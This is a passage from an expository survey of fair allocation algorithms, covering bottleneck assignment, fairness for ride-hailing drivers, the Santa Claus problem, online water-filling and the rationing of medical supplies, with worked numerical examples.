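The utilitarian rule puts A in job 1, B in job 2 and C in job 3. The total is 22, but C gets only 1.

Finding the matching with the highest floor is called the *bottleneck assignment problem*. To solve it, we pick a threshold *t*, delete every pair worth less than *t*, and check whether the remaining pairs contain a *perfect matching*, which gives everybody a job. We raise the threshold if they do and lower it if they don't. At *t* = 4, only A can take job 3, but B and C can fill the other two jobs, so a perfect matching exists. At *t* = 5, nobody can take job 3, which leaves two jobs for three people. The highest possible floor is therefore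 4.

The method works because a matching that gives everybody at least *t* uses only pairs worth at least *t*, so the deletions remove none of its pairs. With 1,000 people and 1,000 items, there are at most a million different values, and halving the range at each step finds the floor in about 20 tests. Glazner and Leshem show that, with equal numbers of people and items, the answer stays the same even if the planner may give one person several items, because any allocation with a floor above zero must give everybody exactly one.

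Two matchings reach the floor of 4, and A takes job 3 in both. If B takes job 2 and C takes job 1, the total is 19. If B and C swap, it is 17. The threshold method may return either matching because it optimises only the floor, but leximin picks the first because (4, 6, 9) beats (4, 5, 8). Its total is 3 below the original 22, a loss of 14 per cent. The loss tends to be much smaller in large markets with random values, and a lottery over matchings could raise the lowest *expected* value above 4.

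### Assigning trips to drivers

*Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in On-Demand Ridesourcing* (Lesmana, Zhang and Bei, 2019) applies the threshold method to a platform that assigns batches of trip requests to drivers. A driver's share is their total from past trips plus the value of the new one, which is the length of the trip minus the time it takes to reach the passenger. Some drivers may have to wait, so the method gives each driver an imaginary request worth zero that nobody else can take.

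The REASSIGN algorithm lets the platform choose a floor equal to a fraction λ of the highest possible floor. It starts from the assignment with the highest total. If a driver is below the chosen floor, the algorithm gives them the trip they would have in the fair assignment. If another driver already has that trip, that driver moves to their own trip in the fair assignment, and so on. The algorithm stops when nobody is below the floor.

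Let *E* be the highest possible total, *n* the number of drivers, and Δ the largest difference between two drivers' values for the same trip. Lesmana and colleagues prove that the total after reassignment is at least

2/(2 + λ) × (*E* − *n*Δ).

If every trip is worth the same to all drivers who can serve it, Δ is zero. The platform then keeps at least 80 per cent of the highest total at λ = 1/2 and at least two thirds at λ = 1, and no algorithm can guarantee more.

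A small example comes close to the limit. A new driver has earned nothing and a colleague has earned 100. Both can serve a trip worth 100, but only the new driver can serve another worth 99. The total is highest when the new driver takes the trip worth 99 and the colleague takes the one worth 100, which leaves them with 99 and 200. To raise the lower income, the platform must give the new driver the trip worth 100 and leave the colleague without one. Both then have 100, and the total falls from 299 to 200.

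The guarantee is weaker when some drivers are much further from the passenger than others. If the highest total averages 1,000 seconds per driver and Δ is 200 seconds, the platform is guaranteed to keep only 53 per cent of that total at λ = 1.

Lesmana and colleagues tested REASSIGN on New York taxi records from May 2013. They designed one test to make the loss in the total large, with 105 to 142 requests in a single batch, a fifth more drivers than requests, and low past totals for one driver in six. The worst-off driver had 51 seconds under the assignment with the highest total and 328 under the fair assignment, which reduced the total by less than 6 per cent. The fair assignment achieved this minimum by leaving drivers waiting only if they already had at least 328 seconds. The total includes past trips, so the loss is larger as a share of the new trips alone.

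A longer test avoided this problem by starting all 2,000 drivers at zero and assigning trips every 30 seconds for two hours. The theorem doesn't cover a series of batches, because each assignment changes where drivers are when the next requests come in. Even so, the fairest setting barely reduced total value on average over ten days.

### Looking beyond the current batch

REASSIGN ignores where a trip ends, so it may send a driver to a remote area with few passengers. *Learning to Assign* (Shi, Tong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a system called LAF, which learns from experience how much a driver can expect to earn in each area and adds this to the value of a trip. In simulations of three cities over 21 days, LAF's total earnings were on average 20 per cent higher than REASSIGN's, and its unfairness score was 69 per cent lower. This score sums how far each driver's hourly earnings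 fall behind those of the best-paid driver, whereas REASSIGN tries to raise only the lowest earnings.

*Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform* (Kang, Chan and colleagues, 2024) adds a forecast of future requests. In a test on a week of New York data with 20 drivers, the lowest total for any driver was 4,566 under the new method, 3,002 under LAF and 2,219 under REASSIGN. The comparison favours the new method, because Kang and colleagues replaced the other two methods' fairness goals with their own goal of reducing the variance of drivers' totals.

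Low variance can be very bad for the worst-off. In the same test, a simple greedy method that aimed for low variance gave drivers almost equal totals of about −75,700 each, because they travelled further to reach passengers than they did carrying them. Every driver would have been better off not working. In *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021) found a milder version of this problem. Their driver-fairness objectives narrowed the spread of incomes by lowering incomes across the board, and did not raise the lowest.

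### Taking turns

If the same items are available repeatedly, people can take turns. Suppose two workers are assigned one shift each per day, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. One of them must get 0 on the first day, but if they swap on the second day, each has a total of 1.

*Fairness in Repeated Matching* (Lim, Neoh and Teh, 2025) studies this problem for any number of people who each receive one item per round, with each person's values added up over all rounds. The threshold method solves it for a single round. With two or more rounds, deciding whether everyone can reach a given total is NP-complete, even if every value is 0, 1/2 or 1. The paper gives a fast method that falls short of the best possible minimum total by an amount that does not grow with the number of rounds, so the shortfall becomes negligible over a long series.

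A planner might also want the floor to be as high as possible after every round, in case the series ends early. Lim and colleagues prove that such a schedule always exists for two people, but not always for three or more.

### The Santa Claus problem

In the *Santa Claus problem*, a planner divides indivisible gifts among children and tries to make the least happy child as happy as possible. A child can receive any number of gifts, and the child's happiness is the sum of their values.

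The threshold method no longer works when a child can receive several gifts, because how much a gift helps depends on what else the child gets. Suppose two children both value five gifts at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Repeatedly giving the most valuable remaining gift to the child with the lower total produces totals of 17 and 13. The best division is 8 + 7 and 6 + 5 + 4, which gives each child 15. Checking every division becomes impractical as the number of gifts grows, since there are about 6 × 10¹⁷ ways to divide 60 gifts between two children.

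When all children value the gifts identically, fast methods can still get as close to the best floor as the planner likes. The problem is harder when children want different gifts and some gifts are each enough to satisfy a child. In the next example, a child who wants a gift values it at 2 if it is big and 1 if it is small.

| Child | Wants this big gift | Wants these small gifts |
|---|---|---|
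| 1 | X | a, b |
| 2 | X | c, d |
| 3 | Y | a, c |
| 4 | Y | b, d |

The gifts have a combined value of 8, which is enough to give every child 2. But only one of children 1 and 2 can have X, so the other needs both a and b or both c and d. Similarly, child 3 or child 4 needs both a and c or both b and d. Whichever pairs we choose, they share a gift, so somebody gets at most 1. In a large problem, each decision about a big gift affects which small gifts other children need, and these effects can spread through the whole group.

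### Why no fast method can guarantee more than half

In 2005 Ivona Bezáková and Varsha Dani proved that no efficient method can guarantee more than half of the best possible floor unless P equals NP. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. This is still the strongest known limit, according to *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus* (Boehmer and Huang, 2026).

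The factor of one half comes from turning another hard problem into a Santa Claus problem. In that problem, a hospital has equal numbers of doctors, nurses and drivers, and a list of permitted ambulance crews with one of each. It wants to choose crews so that each person is in exactly one crew. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete.

Each permitted crew becomes a child, and each nurse and each driver becomes a small gift worth 1 to the crews that include them. For each doctor on *k* permitted crews, there are *k* − 1 big gifts, each worth 2 to any of those crews. At least one of the doctor's crews gets no big gift and can reach 2 only by getting both its nurse and its driver. Every child can therefore have 2 exactly when the hospital can form its crews. Otherwise, some child gets at most 1. A method that guaranteed more than half of the best floor would always find an allocation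 with a floor of 2 when one exists, so it would also solve the hospital's problem.

The problem remains hard even if a few people are allowed to receive too little. *Scheduling Problems with Constrained Rejections* (2025) proves that, even when everybody could receive at least some amount *T*, it is NP-hard to find an allocation that gives nearly everybody nearly *T*, where "nearly" means within some small fixed percentages.

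### The configuration linear program

Planners often start by treating items as divisible, which turns the problem into a linear program. Its solution can greatly overstate how much the worst-off person can receive. If two children want the same gift, worth 10 to each, and there is no other gift, the linear program gives each child half, for a minimum value of 5. The true minimum is zero, because the gift can't be split and one child gets nothing.

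Splitting does little harm when every item is small, because the program has a solution in which each person loses at most one split item to rounding. *Trusted Advice for Scheduling on Unrelated Machines* (2026) uses this to show that a planner who already knew where the large items go in the best allocation could place the rest almost perfectly. If "large" means worth at least a tenth of the best floor, the planner could guarantee 90 per cent of that floor. Most of the difficulty is therefore in placing the large items.

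Nikhil Bansal and Maxim Sviridenko introduced a better program in 2006. For a target *T*, a *configuration* for a person is any bundle worth at least *T* to them. The *configuration linear program* chooses a weight *x*(*p*, *C*) ≥ 0 for each person *p* and each of their configurations *C*, subject to two conditions:

- For each person, the weights of their configurations add up to at least 1.
- For each item, the weights of all the configurations that contain it, for all people, add up to at most 1.

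With two children and one gift, each child would need the whole gift to reach any target above zero, so the program correctly gives zero. The number of bundles may be enormous, but Bansal and Sviridenko showed how to find the highest possible target, *T**, to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time.

The best floor is never higher than *T**, but it can be lower. In the example with four children, we can give every child half of a big gift and half of their pair of small gifts. This uses each gift exactly once, so *T** is 2, while the best floor is 1. The *integrality gap* is the largest possible ratio of *T** to the best floor. If the gap is at most 4, some allocation gives everybody at least a quarter of *T**.

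### What an approximation guarantees

Suppose the best possible floor is 100. A method that guarantees a quarter of the optimum gives everyone at least 25, and it may do much better. But someone who would get 100 or more in the best allocation may get only 25. The guarantee also doesn't cover how much people above the floor receive, so it approximates maximin rather than leximin. The table gives the best guarantees for *n* people and *m* items when the value of a person's items is the sum of their individual values.

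| How people value items | Fraction of the best floor that an efficient method can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Everybody values each item equally | Any fraction below 1 |
| Each item has one value, but only some people want it | Just under 1/4 |
| Values differ freely | About 1/√*n*, or about 1/*m*^ε for any fixed ε > 0 |

The middle row is the *restricted* version, which includes the examples with four children and with ambulance crews. Boehmer and Huang credit the guarantee of just under a quarter to Siu-Wing Cheng and Yuchen Mao. *Distributed Santa Claus via Global Rounding* (2026) describes a standard simplification. If the aim is to give each child a quarter of a target *T*, any child who gets a gift worth at least *T*/4 needs nothing more. The remaining children need bundles of smaller gifts.

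Better allocations exist, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently. Boehmer and Huang prove that the integrality gap in the restricted version is at most 3.4, down from 3.534 in a 2023 paper by Penny Haxell and Tibor Szabó. Some allocation therefore gives everybody at least 29 per cent of *T**. A planner can calculate *T** and so knows that this minimum is achievable, but the proof doesn't show which gifts to give to whom. The gap cannot be below 2, as the example with four children shows.

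Their proof uses a graph with a point for each minimal bundle that would satisfy a child. Two points are joined if they belong to different children and share a gift. The goal is to pick one point per child with no two joined. Boehmer and Huang use a relative of Hall's marriage theorem in which a number from topology replaces the count of items open to each group. Such a choice exists if, for every group of children, this number is at least the size of the group.

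When people's values for an item can differ freely, the configuration program is much less useful because its integrality gap grows in proportion to √*n*, where *n* is the number of people. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*, give a method that matches this limit up to a constant factor. It uses the program's solution to assign large items by a random matching, then divides the other items into bundles. With 100 people, √*n* is 10, so the method guarantees a floor of a constant times one tenth of the best possible floor.

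*On Allocating Goods to Maximize Fairness* (Chakrabarty, Chuzhoy and Khanna, 2009) gives a better guarantee unless there are vastly more items than people. With *m* = 1,000,000 items and ε = 0.1, *m*^ε is only about 4. But the running time is *m* raised to a power that grows in proportion to 1/ε, so finding an allocation with a good guarantee can take far too long. Nobody has proved that an efficient method can guarantee a fixed fraction for any number of people, and nobody has ruled out an efficient method that guarantees half.

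The method of Chen and colleagues also covers *subadditive* values, for which a bundle may be worth less than its items separately, as when a child gets two copies of the same book. The previous guarantee was 1/(2*n* − 1), or 1/199 for 100 people. For these values, they also prove that no method can do much better than 1/√*n* if the number of questions it asks about people's values grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. This limit holds even if P equals NP.

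If there are only slightly more items than people, the threshold method still gives a useful guarantee. In the best allocation everybody has at least one item (unless the best floor is zero), so nobody has more than *m* − *n* + 1. Each person's favourite item in their bundle is therefore worth at least 1/(*m* − *n* + 1) of the best floor. Giving each person only that item produces a matching, so the matching with the highest floor does at least as well. With 10 people and 12 items, this guarantees everybody at least a third of the best floor, even before the planner hands out the last two items.

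*Optimizing the Envy Cycle Elimination Algorithm* (Celine and Suksompong, 2026) uses this matching as the first step of a method that also limits envy. The planner gives each later item to somebody whom nobody envies, and lets people exchange bundles whenever everyone in a cycle prefers the next person's. Nobody's share falls in value, so the guarantee still holds at the end. Simpler rules that repeatedly choose the person or item with the highest value can leave somebody with nothing when there are three or more people, even if everybody could have had something. But in tests with random values, choosing the most valuable person-item pair at each step usually produced a higher minimum value on average than starting with the matching.

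## What can be promised when people or goods arrive one at a time?

A relief agency or food bank often has to hand out supplies before it knows what else will arrive or who else will need help. A problem is *online* if people or goods arrive one at a time and the planner must make a final decision about each before seeing the next.

To judge a method without assuming anything about the arrivals, computer scientists imagine an *adversary* who knows the method and chooses the arrivals to make it do as badly as possible. An *oblivious* adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance, so it cannot react to the planner's coin tosses. An *adaptive* adversary chooses each arrival after seeing the planner's earlier decisions. The difference matters only for methods that use chance, because either adversary can predict everything a method without chance will do. *Competitive Analysis for Online Fair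 Division under Multiple Fairness Notions* (Chen and Tan, 2026) defines the *competitive ratio* as the worst-case ratio of what the online method achieves to what full knowledge of the arrivals would allow.

Suppose two indivisible items arrive one at a time for two people, A and B, and the first item suits both. If the planner gives it to A, an adversary can send a second item that suits only A, leaving B with nothing. If the planner gives it to B, the adversary can instead send an item that suits only B. In both cases, the planner could have given each person a suitable item had the second item been known in advance. The best floor is therefore 1 and the planner's floor is 0, so every deterministic method has a competitive ratio of zero.

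Tossing a coin for the first item raises the expected floor to 1/2 against an oblivious adversary, who can't see how the coin lands. It doesn't help against an adaptive adversary, who sees the result before choosing the next item. If the planner could split the first item equally, each person would get half, and B would keep that half whatever came next.

### Water-filling without foresight

Online water-filling divides each arrival among the people who can use it, starting with those who have the least. It can only add to the shares produced by earlier decisions, whereas water-filling with full information sets all the shares together.

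*Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* (Banerjee, Deo-Campo Vuong and Kleinberg, 2026) gives an example with four people (A, B, C and D) and five arrivals. The last two columns of the table list each person's share after each arrival.

| Amount arriving | Who can use it | Online water-filling | Best allocation in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B, D | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 5 | A, B, C | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 1 |
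| 2 | C | 2, 2, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 3, 1 |
| 1 | B, D | 2, 2, 4, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 1 |
| 2 | C, D | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |

A can use only the second arrival, while C can also use two later ones. Water-filling allocates each arrival without information about later ones, so it gives A and C 2 units each, and A stays at 2. With all the arrivals known in advance, everyone could have received 3 units.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that no other deterministic method has a better competitive ratio than water-filling, for any objective that never improves when a poorer person gives something to a richer one. Such objectives include raising the smallest share, raising the product of the shares, and reducing the variance or the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. The result holds even if the other methods are given the number of people, the number of arrivals, the total quantity and the objective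 in advance, none of which water-filling uses.

### Majorization

One proof can cover so many objectives because it compares the lists of shares directly, using the sums of the *k* smallest shares, as Lorenz dominance does. If two lists have the same total, the first *majorizes* the second when, for every *k*, the sum of its *k* smallest shares is no larger than the second's. The first list is then the less equal of the two. In the example, the sums are 2, 4, 8 and 12 for (2, 2, 4, 4) and 3, 6, 9 and 12 for (3, 3, 3, 3), so the first list majorizes the second.

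Majorization does not rank every pair of lists. The running sums of (1, 4, 4) are 1, 5 and 9, and those of (2, 2, 5) are 2, 4 and 9, so neither list majorizes the other. But for any sequence of arrivals, one feasible list of shares is at least as equal as every other feasible list. That list is the best result in hindsight for all the objectives at once, so the planner can measure the loss without first choosing an objective.

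The proof first finds the worst sequences for water-filling. A sequence is *nested* if people can only drop out, so that everyone who can use an arrival could also use all the earlier ones. Banerjee and colleagues turn any sequence into a nested one in three steps:

1. Where water-filling gave a person none of an arrival, delete that person from the list of those who can use it.
2. Sort the arrivals by the level to which water-filling raised the people who received them, lowest first.
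3. Let each arrival also be used by everyone who can use a later one.

Water-filling's result on the new sequence is at least as unequal as before, and the best result in hindsight is at least as equal. In the example, water-filling's shares change from (2, 2, 4, 4) to (2, 2, 5, 3), although equal shares of 3 are still possible.

The rest of the proof compares water-filling with other methods on nested sequences. Whenever someone must drop out, the adversary picks the person who has received least. This person leaves with at most the average share of those still eligible, and with exactly the average under water-filling, because it keeps their shares equal. If earlier leavers received less than under water-filling, the average among the rest is higher, but never by enough to make up the difference. The sums of the smallest shares are therefore no larger than under water-filling. This means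 that for any sequence that is bad for water-filling, there is one that is at least as bad for the other method.

Randomizing can still help with some objectives. Suppose a planner succeeds only if two people both get more than half a unit. The first unit suits both, and the second suits only one. Water-filling gives each person half of the first unit, so the planner fails because one person stays at exactly half. Giving the whole first unit to one person at random succeeds half the time against an oblivious adversary. Banerjee and colleagues show that randomizing has no such advantage if the objective treats everyone alike and is *concave*, which means that averaging two lists of shares gives a value at least as high as the average of their values. The smallest share is one such objective. Against an adaptive adversary, randomizing does not help with any of the objectives in the theorem.

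### What is left for the worst-off

The best possible guarantee can still be very weak. Suppose the first unit suits all *n* people. However the planner divides it, somebody gets at most 1/*n*. The adversary then sends *n* − 1 more units that suit everyone except that person. In hindsight, the planner could have given that person the whole first unit and each of the others one later unit. The best floor is therefore 1, but the planner's floor is at most 1/*n*. With 100 people, no deterministic method can guarantee more than 1 per cent of the best floor.

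Randomizing the allocation does not raise this limit. An oblivious adversary knows the probabilities the planner uses, so it can find someone whose expected share of the first unit is at most 1/*n*. The expected floor cannot exceed that person's expected share.

Water-filling does guarantee 1/*n*. Let A be any person, and let *L* be A's final share. When a unit arrives that A can use, water-filling never raises the people who receive it above A's current level, which is at most *L*. So nobody receives more than *L* in total from the units A can use, and those units add up to at most *nL*. A therefore gets at least 1/*n* of everything A could have used.

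Splitting each arrival equally among the people who can use it, regardless of what they already have, gives the same worst-case guarantee as water-filling. In the example with four people, though, equal splitting would leave A with 1.67 units instead of 2.

Other objectives lose much less. The table applies the formulas of Banerjee and colleagues to groups of 4 and 100 people.

| Objective | Guarantee with 4 people | Guarantee with 100 people |
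|---|---|---|
| Smallest share | 25% of the best | 1% of the best |
| Geometric mean of the shares | 45% of the best | 2.6% of the best |
| Total use, if nobody can use more than 1 unit | 71% of the best | 64% of the best |
| Largest share, to be kept low | 2.1 times the lowest possible | 5.2 times the lowest possible |

An online planner can guarantee at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the achievable total use, but almost none of the achievable minimum.

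The worst case also requires the adversary to exclude the person who has received least. In practice, a small first delivery does not usually cause a hospital to lose access to later ones. No promise better than 1/*n* can hold for every sequence, but a planner who knows something about future arrivals can do better.

### Units that cannot be split

*Optimal Online Equitable Allocation with Indivisible Resources* (Deo-Campo Vuong, 2026) proves a matching theorem for whole units. Its method, *Brick-Laying*, gives each unit to the eligible person who has the least. If several units arrive in a batch, it chooses the assignment that minimizes the sum of the squared shares. The model covers many kinds of constraint, such as batches in which each item suits different people, or requests that a network must route to servers. Against an adaptive adversary, no method, even a randomized one, has a better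 competitive ratio than Brick-Laying for any objective that never improves when a poorer person gives to a richer one. Against an oblivious adversary, the theorem covers only deterministic methods.

The choice between tied allocations in an early batch can lead to a worse final allocation. In Deo-Campo Vuong's example, three people share five items that arrive in two batches. After the first batch, Brick-Laying can produce either (2, 1, 0) or (1, 2, 0), which are equally good at that point. If it produces (2, 1, 0), the best choice in the second batch gives one item each to the first and third persons, for a result of (3, 1, 1). Starting from (1, 2, 0) would have allowed (2, 2, 1).

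Brick-Laying is optimal for the smallest share only in the sense that every deterministic method can leave someone with nothing. Suppose nine units arrive that suit all ten people. Someone gets none of them, and the adversary then sends 81 more units that suit everyone except that person. With full knowledge of the arrivals, everyone could have received nine units, but the excluded person has nothing.

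The results are no better when people value the goods differently. In *Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division*, Neoh and Teh (2026) consider a weaker aim than a high floor. Each person's bundle, counted together with some fixed number of other goods, should be worth a fixed fraction of 1/*n* of their value for all the goods. No online method can guarantee this against an adaptive adversary, however small the fraction, even if the planner knows how many goods will arrive and at most two people want each one. Random methods also have limits. In *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary*, Cohen, Teh and Wooldridge (2026) show that when there are many people, every random method has a sequence of goods on which it will almost certainly fail to limit envy to a single good, even approximately.

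Information about people's values makes some guarantees possible. A person's *maximin share* is the most they could be sure of getting if they divided all the goods into *n* bundles and received the one they liked least. *Online Maximin-Share Allocation with MMS Advice* (2026) studies a planner who knows this number for each person in advance. Even if the planner also knows each person's total value for the goods, no method can guarantee everyone more than a fraction

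1 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*)

of their maximin share. This is 67 per cent for two people and 19 per cent for 100, and the paper gives methods that come close to the limit when *n* is large.

*Online Fair Division* (2025) proves that when all the goods are there at the start and people arrive one at a time, no method can guarantee any positive fraction of the maximin share, even for two people, without knowing what later arrivals will value. But if each person belongs to one of a few known types and chance determines who arrives, a planner can give everyone arbitrarily close to half of their maximin share in the long run, under mild assumptions.

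### Treating similar people alike

Some online methods pursue a different kind of fairness. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (En, Faenza and colleagues, 2026) studies programmes that place refugees in host communities as they arrive. A programme that maximises total employment might send one refugee to a city with many jobs, then send another with almost the same profile to a remote area to keep the next place in the city for a better match.

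In their model, people arrive in batches of fixed size, drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The planner assigns each batch by lottery, without exceeding the available resources, and tries to maximise the total value of the placements. A placement is worth between 0 and 1. For any two people in the same batch, the difference between their expected values must be at most

(distance between the two people) / γ,

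where the distance measures how much they differ and the planner chooses γ. If two people are 0.1 apart and γ is 2, their expected values may differ by at most 0.05. Identical people in the same batch must have the same expected value, though one may still get a better placement in the draw.

With full information and γ of at least 1/2, the best fair allocation keeps at least a constant times 1/γ of the highest possible total. This guarantee weakens as the fairness requirement becomes stricter. When batches arrive one at a time, the expected shortfall from the fair optimum over *T* batches grows at most in proportion to √*T*. The bound on the average shortfall per batch therefore falls towards zero, halving each time the number of batches quadruples. This is possible because the planner can learn from earlier batches what later ones will look like. It would be impossible if an adversary chose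 the batches.

En and colleagues tested their method on survey data from refugee households in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia. It achieved a total value close to the optimum with full information, while a standard online method without the fairness rule violated that rule for a significant proportion of people.

The rule protects people from arbitrary differences, but it does not give priority to the worst-off. It allows everyone in a batch to do equally badly, and it does not compare people who arrive in different weeks.

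Borst and Springer (2026), in *Beyond the Half-Approximation*, limit envy between groups instead. For divisible items, their method shares each arrival equally among the groups that can use it until their members reach a threshold, then switches to ordinary water-filling. With a threshold of about 0.79, it guarantees 55 per cent of the highest possible total, and it guarantees each group 55 per cent of what that group could have gained from any other group's items. Without a fairness requirement, the best possible guarantee for the total is 63 per cent, so limiting envy in this model lowers the guarantee by about 8 percentage points.

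### Rationing supplies as needs emerge

In spring 2020, as COVID-19 spread, American states asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency for medical equipment at different times. The agency had to decide how much to send to the first states without knowing what the others would need. *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz, 2021) models this problem with a fixed, divisible supply and *n* sites that reveal their needs in turn and receive one delivery each. The planner knows the probabilities of different needs in advance, and one site's needs may help to predict another's.

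A site's share is its *fill rate*, the fraction of its need that the planner meets. Raising the lowest fill rate is weighted maxmin fairness with needs as the weights, so a planner who knew all the needs would use proportional division.

Their policy, *projected proportional allocation*, treats the expected future need as if it were certain. If *s* is the remaining supply, *d* the current site's need and *m* the expected total need of later sites, given everything seen so far, the site receives

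the smaller of *d* and *s* × *d* / (*d* + *m*).

Suppose an agency has 100 ventilators. The first site needs 40, and the agency expects later sites to need 120, so it sends 100 × 40/160 = 25. The second site needs 60, and the agency now expects a further need of 90, so it sends 75 × 60/150 = 30. The last site needs only 45, which is what remains. The fill rates are 62.5, 50 and 100 per cent. If the agency had known all three needs in advance, it could have filled 69 per cent of each.

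### Guarantees before and after needs are known

In the model of Manshadi and colleagues, the uncertainty comes from people's needs rather than from a lottery. They judge policies by two measures. The ex post measure takes the lowest fill rate in each possible outcome and averages these rates over the outcomes. The ex ante measure averages each site's fill rate over the outcomes, then takes the lowest average. It is always at least as high as the ex post measure, because a site that does badly in one outcome may do well in another.

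A small example shows how they differ. Supply is 1 unit, and three outcomes are equally likely: neither of two sites needs anything, only the first needs 1 unit, or each needs 1 unit. A site that needs nothing counts as fully served. If the first site needs 1 unit, the second has a 1/2 chance of needing 1 unit too. The policy therefore gives the first site 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 and keeps 1/3 for the second.

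The lowest fill rate is 1, 2/3 or 1/3 in the three outcomes, so the ex post measure, their average, is 2/3. Giving the first site any amount from half a unit to the whole unit would produce the same average, because the lowest fill rate would rise in one outcome by as much as it fell in another. But only 2/3 of a unit gives both sites the same expected fill rate, 7/9. Meeting the first site's need in full would lower the second site's expected fill rate to 2/3.

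Manshadi and colleagues prove that their policy has the best possible guarantee on both measures. The guarantees depend on the ratio μ of expected total need to supply. When μ is at most 1, they are

1 − *n*μ/(2(*n* + 1)) ex post, and 1 − μ/4 ex ante.

The table gives the guaranteed fill rates for four sites.

| Expected need / supply | Fill rate if total need were certain | Ex post guarantee | Ex ante guarantee |
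|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 31% | 50% |

For any number of sites and any level of scarcity, the policy achieves at least half of the value in the second column ex post and at least three quarters of it ex ante. Uncertainty is most harmful, in relative terms, when expected need equals supply.

These guarantees use an easier benchmark than the competitive ratio. They compare the policy with the fill rate that would be possible if total need always equalled its average. The competitive ratio compares it with a planner who knows the actual needs. No policy can guarantee more than 1/ln(*n* + 1) of that planner's expected lowest fill rate, or about 22 per cent for 100 sites. In the worst case, supplies are very scarce, the number of sites in need is equally likely to be anything from 1 to *n*, and those sites all need the same amount. The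 planner who knows the needs can give everything to the first site when it is the only one in need, but an online planner must hold most of the supply back.

Under a simpler policy, the planner fills a fixed percentage of each site's need until supplies run out. The American government initially did something like this, allocating a fixed percentage of each state's estimated needs. When expected need equals supply, the best fixed rate guarantees only 41 per cent ex post, because the planner cannot change it as information comes in. A fixed rate can have the better guarantee when total need is easy to predict, with a standard deviation below about 30 per cent of the mean.

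Proportional division rewards sites that exaggerate their needs. Manshadi and colleagues assume that sites report honestly, arguing that authorities can check needs in a disaster and punish false claims.

### A simulated epidemic

Manshadi and colleagues tested the policy on an epidemic simulated with a standard model of how COVID-19 spreads. Four towns of 1,000 people each lay in a line. The infection started in the first town and usually peaked about three weeks later in each successive one. A town's need was its highest number of infected people at any one time. Supply equalled the average total need, but the total varied widely, with a standard deviation of 66 per cent of the mean.

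The table gives the average lowest fill rate over 1,000 runs. In the last two columns, the planner's model overestimated or underestimated needs by about 25 per cent.

| Policy | Correct model | Needs overestimated | Needs underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected proportional allocation | 78.2% | 77.6% | 77.8% |
| Best fixed fill rate | 54.4% | 46.9% | 54.4% |
| Near-exact optimisation of the ex post measure | 78.5% | 78.3% | 74.4% |
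| Full knowledge of needs | 83.1% | 83.1% | 83.1% |

With the correct model, the policy reached 94 per cent of what full knowledge would have allowed, well above its guarantee of 60 per cent. The best fixed fill rate was 100 per cent, which amounts to first come, first served. When the model overestimated needs, the best fixed rate fell to 49 per cent and left 22 per cent of the supply unused while towns still needed it. Projected proportional allocation left only 1 per cent unused.

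The near-exact optimisation did slightly better with the correct model, but it needed the full probability distribution of needs and a million simulated epidemics to estimate it. It did worse when the model underestimated needs, because it sometimes gave away too much early and left almost nothing for the last town. These results come from simulated needs in four towns of equal size, so they are weaker evidence of how the policy would perform on states' actual requests.

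## Can a ride-hailing platform protect drivers, riders and its own profit at once?

The guarantees in the last section were weak partly because most had to hold for any sequence of arrivals. A ride-hailing platform has records of when and where people ask for rides, so it can plan for typical demand. Its difficulty is that every match affects the driver, the rider and the platform itself.

Drivers and riders can also refuse each other. *Balancing the Tradeoff between Profit and Fairness in Rideshare Platforms* (Nanda, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites a report that black passengers waited on average 1 minute 43 seconds longer than white passengers and were 4 per cent more likely to have a driver cancel. *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare* (Xu and Xu, 2020) cites a report that black drivers earned $13.96 an hour, while all other drivers averaged $16.08.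 Large gaps can also arise without prejudice. In the simulations in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* (Bokányi and Hannák, 2019), drivers who performed identically often had vastly different incomes.

A platform that only wants profit may widen such gaps, because it gains by making the offers that people are most likely to accept.

### Planning for average demand

The methods in this section use similar models. A fixed set of drivers is available at the start of a period, such as an hour, and riders then arrive one at a time. A rider's *type* records where they are, where they want to go and which demographic group they belong to. The platform knows how often each type arrives on average, and how likely each driver and rider are to accept each other. It must find each rider a driver immediately or turn the rider away, whereas the method of Lesmana and colleagues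 assigns requests in batches. A driver who takes a ride is busy for the rest of the period.

The platform first solves a linear program for an average hour to decide how many times, on average, to offer each type of rider to each driver, without giving any driver more than one ride on average. No real method can do better than this plan, because any method's average number of offers must satisfy the same constraints.

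The platform then turns the plan into probabilities. Suppose two riders of some type arrive per hour on average, and the plan offers a certain driver half a rider of this type per hour. Each time such a rider arrives, the platform picks that driver with probability 1/4. If the driver is already busy, the platform does not make the offer.

This last step loses some rides. Suppose the plan gives a driver one ride per hour on average, and everyone accepts. The platform picks the driver at random times, so in some hours it picks them twice and in others not at all. The chance that it doesn't pick them in a given hour is 1/*e*, or 37 per cent, so the driver serves 0.63 rides per hour on average.

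Better methods exist if the only goal is to make as many matches as possible. *Optimal Online Stochastic Matching* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) proves that the best possible competitive ratio is about 0.82 when the platform knows the distribution of arrivals, and strictly lower when it does not. Fairness makes the problem harder because the platform can no longer treat all matches as interchangeable.

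### Protecting riders from refusals

Nanda and colleagues study peak hours, when drivers can afford to be selective. They define fairness to riders as the lowest service rate of any type, where a type's service rate is

(expected number of rides) / (expected number of requests).

The platform makes one plan for profit and another for fairness. For each rider, it follows the profit plan with probability α and the fairness plan with probability β, and otherwise turns the rider away. It suspends drivers who refuse rides too often.

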